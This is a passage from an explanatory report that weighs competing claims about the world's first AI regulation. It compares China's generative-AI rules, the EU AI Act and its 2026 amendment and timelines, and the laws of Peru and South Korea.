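Peru's law counts against the claim that the Interim Measures were the world's first national law on AI, a description that would overstate the measures' legal rank in any case. The law does not affect the narrower claim about generative AI, and it came almost six months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect.

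### The candidates compared

| Measure | In force | National? | Binding? | Written for generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, HB 2678 | 1 July 2019 | No | Yes | No, covers images made by any means |
| Texas, SB 751 | 1 September 2019 | No | Yes | Aimed at deepfakes, but does not mention AI |
| California, AB 730 and AB 602 | 1 January 2020 | No | Yes | Aimed at deepfakes and other manipulated media |
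| China, audio and video rules | 1 January 2020 | Yes | Yes, though probably of lower rank | In part, for audio and video |
| China, recommendation rules | 1 March 2022 | Yes | Yes | In part |
| China, Deep Synthesis Provisions | 10 January 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the name "deep synthesis" |
| Italy, Replika order | 2 February 2023 | Yes | On one company | No, applies privacy law |
| Italy, ChatGPT order | 30 March 2023 | Yes | On one company | No, applies privacy law |
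| Peru, Law No. 31814 | July 2023 | Yes | Yes, but mostly principles | No, covers AI in general |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No foreign measure in the table is both national and earlier than January 2023. But the table includes only the best-known cases, so an earlier national rule may have existed. A short clause in some country's criminal or election law could easily have gone unnoticed abroad, as China's 2019 rules mostly did.

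### Sheehan's "detailed, binding regulations"

A more careful version of the claim appears in the summary of Sheehan's 2024 study. Sheehan writes there that China was "the first country" to bring in "detailed, binding regulations" for several widespread uses of AI, and dates this to 2021 and 2022. "Country" excludes the American states, and "binding" excludes the ethical guidelines that many governments had published. "Detailed" probably excludes the few clauses on deep learning in China's 2019 rules, which fit Sheehan's description of "stopgap measures" between 2017 and 2020.

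Sheehan is referring to recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. The years in the claim match when regulators signed the two sets of rules. Each set took effect the following year, so by date in force the claim should refer to 2022 and 2023. Elsewhere in the study, Sheehan more cautiously describes China's rules since 2021 as "some of the first major moves by an AI power".

Sheehan's sentence refers to two sets of rules that predate the Interim Measures, one of which already covered generative AI. It implies that the Interim Measures were not China's first detailed rules on the technology, and therefore not the world's first. If a writer changes the date to 2023 and quotes the sentence in a discussion of the Interim Measures, it looks like expert support for the view that those measures came first.

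### A licence before launch

Zhang makes a narrower claim, that China is "the first and only country" to require a licence before a company launches a generative AI service. Zhang infers this from the security assessment and algorithm filing. Lawyers whom Zhang cites say the assessment is stricter than the usual one for online services and takes considerable time.

The written rules do not quite amount to a licensing requirement, because a company normally applies for a licence before it opens for business. Han Kun explains that the 2021 recommendation rules require a provider to file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, and the CAC's January 2022 draft on deep synthesis kept the same deadline. Sheehan also describes the assessment that goes with the registry as a self-assessment.

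Regulators have been stricter in practice than the text requires. Since they began to hold back filings in 2023, a company has needed their approval to launch a public chatbot. Zhang's term "licence" describes this better than the official term "filing".

The claim that China was first is plausible on this reading. The American state laws apply only after someone has made or spread a fake. The Garante's conditions for ChatGPT were more like a licence, but applied to one product already on the market.

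The claim that China is the only country with such a requirement is harder to defend. Zhang does not compare the requirement with other countries' laws, and the paper dates from early 2024, so it does not cover anything governments have done since. The requirement also applies only to some generative AI services. A safer claim is that China was probably the first country to require companies to get official approval before offering the public a general-purpose chatbot.

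## The European Union's claim to the first comprehensive AI law

The European Union describes its AI Act, adopted in 2024, as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. Because the EU is not a country, this could be true even if China was the first country to regulate generative AI. But EU institutions have also called the Act the first AI law, or the first AI rules of any kind, and those claims are harder to defend because several Chinese rules were already in force.

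### What the institutions wrote

The European Parliament used the narrower wording almost as soon as there was a deal. On 9 December 2023, its negotiators reached a provisional agreement with the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. Three days later, a Montenegrin university site reposted a Parliament article, HPC4S3ME's *EU AI Act* (2023), which announced "the world's first comprehensive AI law". Neither institution had formally adopted the Act by then.

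The current version of the European Parliament's article *EU AI Act* opens with the same phrase. Further down, the Parliament writes that the EU adopted "the world's first rules on AI" in June 2024. This is a much bigger claim, because a single earlier rule on any kind of AI would disprove it.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, is no more consistent. Its *AI Act* page calls the Act the "first-ever legal framework on AI" in the first sentence and the "first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide" in the second.

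The Council of the EU has made the broadest claims. Its press release of 21 May 2024 announced "the first worldwide rules on AI", a headline preserved in Business Wales' *Artificial intelligence (AI) act*. A copy of the release posted by the University of Barcelona also contains the phrase "the first of its kind in the world", which Science and Technology Daily had used about China's Interim Measures nine months earlier. In December 2026 the Council's *Artificial intelligence act* page still described the Act as "the world's first law on artificial intelligence".

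Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, called it "the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence" in the debate before the vote in March 2024, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing by the Parliament's researchers, calls it "the first binding worldwide horizontal regulation on AI".

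### Vertical and horizontal regulation

Sheehan explains the word "horizontal" by contrasting it with "vertical". Vertical regulation targets one application or form of a technology, such as deepfakes, while horizontal regulation tries to cover all of the technology's applications in one law. Sheehan gives the AI Act as an example of horizontal regulation and describes China's first rules on algorithms and AI as relatively vertical.

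Sheehan also warns that "no regulation is perfectly horizontal or vertical". China's recommendation rules cover uses from social media feeds to estimates of food delivery times. The Interim Measures cover only generative AI, but they apply to many uses of it, from homework help to advertising.

The AI Act leaves much of AI unregulated. The Council states that most AI systems, such as spam filters and AI-powered games, pose little or no risk and that the Act does not regulate them. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that the Act also excludes systems designed only for military, defence or national security purposes.

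A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, made the Act somewhat less horizontal. It moved AI in machinery to a "sectoral approach", so that the machinery rules will set most of the requirements. It also allowed the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties where other product laws already give the same protection. The amendment still describes the Act as laying down "horizontal rules".

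Peru's law of July 2023 also covers AI in general, and it came about a year before the AI Act entered into force. For the Act to be the first comprehensive AI law, "comprehensive" has to mean detailed as well as broad, which excludes Peru's law because it consists mostly of principles. The Parliament researchers' phrase "binding horizontal regulation" excludes it less clearly.

### What the Act requires

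The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics) and emotion recognition at work or in schools. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, grade exams or help decide who gets a loan. Their providers must test them and make sure people can oversee them.

The Council puts chatbots and other systems that generate content in a "limited risk" group. The main requirement for this group is transparency, so that people know when content comes from AI. Deepfakes need a clear label.

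Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers must comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of the content they used for training. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risks", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not include these duties on models. Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025) that the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. So even if a proposal counted as regulation, the 2021 text would be weak evidence that the EU was first to regulate chatbots.

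### The dates side by side

The EU started before China and finished after it:

| Step | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Interim Measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft or proposal | January 2022 | April 2023 | April 2021 |
| Signature or final adoption | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
| Entry into force | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 1 August 2024 |
| Main duties on generative AI | From entry into force | From entry into force | Models from 2 August 2025, transparency from 2 August 2026 |

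The date of entry into force makes the EU's rules seem earlier than they were in practice, because no company had to change anything on that day. The first bans applied from 2 February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, almost two years after China's Interim Measures took effect, and the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

Most of the remaining rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment extended the deadline for Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August. Their providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of newer systems had to comply from August.

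The Council's press release on the amendment, reposted by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, describes this grace period as three months. But the release gives the same December deadline, and the amendment specifies four months. The grace period has now ended. China had required a technical mark on generated content since January 2023, more than three and a half years before the EU's equivalent duty first applied.

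The EU delayed the high-risk rules much longer. They were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to help companies comply. Marcelin reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026.

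The Parliament's public article still gives the old timetable, under which the high-risk duties would apply 36 months after entry into force, in August 2027. The Commission's timeline is a better source for the dates.

These delays don't change when the EU adopted its law, but they weaken any suggestion that a comprehensive system was already operating in 2024. As of December 2026, the part of the Act covering hiring, education and credit still does not apply.

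### How the two systems differ

| Matter | Chinese rules on generative AI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rank | Departmental rules | Legislation passed by the Parliament and the Council |
| Scope | Online services that generate or alter content, and generative AI offered to the public | AI systems sold or used in the EU, with duties that depend on risk, plus general-purpose models |
| Research | Interim Measures exempt work not offered to the public | Excludes systems made only for scientific research |
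| Before launch | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion | Assessment of high-risk systems |
| Penalties | Mostly those in existing statutes, plus suspension of the service | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices |
| Purpose | Control of information, healthy development of the industry | A single market for AI, protection of safety and fundamental rights |

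The difference in scope matters most for AI that the public never sees. A Chinese bank that uses a language model only internally has no duties under the Interim Measures. If a bank in the EU uses a similar model to sort job applications, the Act's strict duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

China regulates public chatbots more strictly than the EU does. The Parliament explains that generative AI like ChatGPT does not count as high-risk in itself, so it does not need the assessment that high-risk systems require before they go on sale. A company can offer an ordinary chatbot in the EU without the kind of official approval that Chinese regulators require in practice. The developer of a very powerful model has extra duties, but these mostly involve doing its own testing and reporting.

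Both the EU and Chinese rules exempt research. The EU's exclusion also covers research and testing on a commercial product before its release, according to recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Chinese exemption is broader because it also covers finished systems that an organisation uses internally.

The EU's maximum fine, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, is far higher than the one the CAC dropped from its April 2023 draft. But the EU maximum applies only to banned practices, which few chatbot companies are likely to engage in.

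The EU's AI Act and China's Interim Measures share some aims despite their political differences. The Act's first recital begins with the aim of improving how the EU's internal market works (Council of the EU, 2024), and the Interim Measures are partly meant to help the industry grow. Both are also meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. The clearest difference is political control of what AI produces. China requires generated content to uphold "Core Socialist Values", while the EU bans certain uses of AI but does not require chatbots to support an official ideology.

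### Which claims can both be true

The claim that China was first to regulate generative AI is compatible with the EU's claim to the first comprehensive AI law, because the Chinese rules covered one technology and the EU's later law covered many uses of AI. Zhang's claim that China was first to propose "comprehensive rules" for generative AI is also compatible with the EU's, because Zhang limits "comprehensive" to that technology.

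"The world's first rules on AI" and "the first worldwide rules on AI" are wrong. When the Council adopted the Act in May 2024, China's Deep Synthesis Provisions had been in force for 16 months and its Interim Measures for nine months. The Commission's phrase "first-ever legal framework on AI" is also wrong without the word "comprehensive", which the Commission adds in its next sentence.

The EU's AI Act was not "the world's first law on artificial intelligence", because Peru's, which is a law in the strict sense, came earlier. The phrase is easier to defend in a comparison with China, whose departmental rules rank below laws. Benifei's "first binding law" would be true only if Peru's principles were too general to count as binding, which depends on how Peru applies them. It is simpler to call the EU's law the first "comprehensive" one.

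The Interim Measures are not the first comprehensive law on AI, because they rank below a law and their scope is too narrow. They don't cover algorithms that screen job applicants or set credit limits, which are typical subjects of the EU's Act.

### Waiting for Brussels

The EU was slower partly because it attempted a much larger law. Sheehan found that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the finished Act, and that people involved in Chinese policy saw going first as a difficulty.

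This makes it harder to see the two "firsts" as the result of a race, and suggests that Chinese policymakers took the EU's proposal seriously long before it became law. An earlier AI Act might not have helped them much with chatbots, though, because the Commission's original text had no chapter on general-purpose models.

### China's own comprehensive law

China had planned a horizontal law of its own. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law that year for the National People's Congress. Chinese scholars expected the law to build on and unify the existing rules, according to Sheehan, who compared its potential importance to that of the EU's Act.

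The government then postponed the plan. A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment links the delay to the same change of mood that softened the Interim Measures. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, the economy was weak, and American export controls threatened their supply of chips. Officials wanted to help the industry catch up, so they made smaller changes to the existing rules instead.

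The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 restored some of the government's confidence. The paper suggested this might lead to stricter control, though the weak economy was a reason for caution. It also noted that China had promised to speed up work on AI laws and regulations, a looser commitment than setting a date for one comprehensive law.

Han Kun's 2026 survey still describes China's AI rules as departmental rules and lower-ranking documents, which suggests that the country was continuing to regulate AI piece by piece. Even if China later passes a comprehensive law, the EU's will have come first.

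### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, 17 months after the EU's AI Act entered into force and five months after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. By either date the EU was first, however broad the Korean act is.

South Korea would have a better case if "first" meant the first comprehensive law to apply in full. Its act came into force just over six months before most of the EU's rules applied and almost two years before the EU's first high-risk duties are due. But the Korean act would also need to cover a similar range of uses, and its main duties would need to apply already. A law's most important duties can begin long after it enters into force, as with the EU's high-risk rules.
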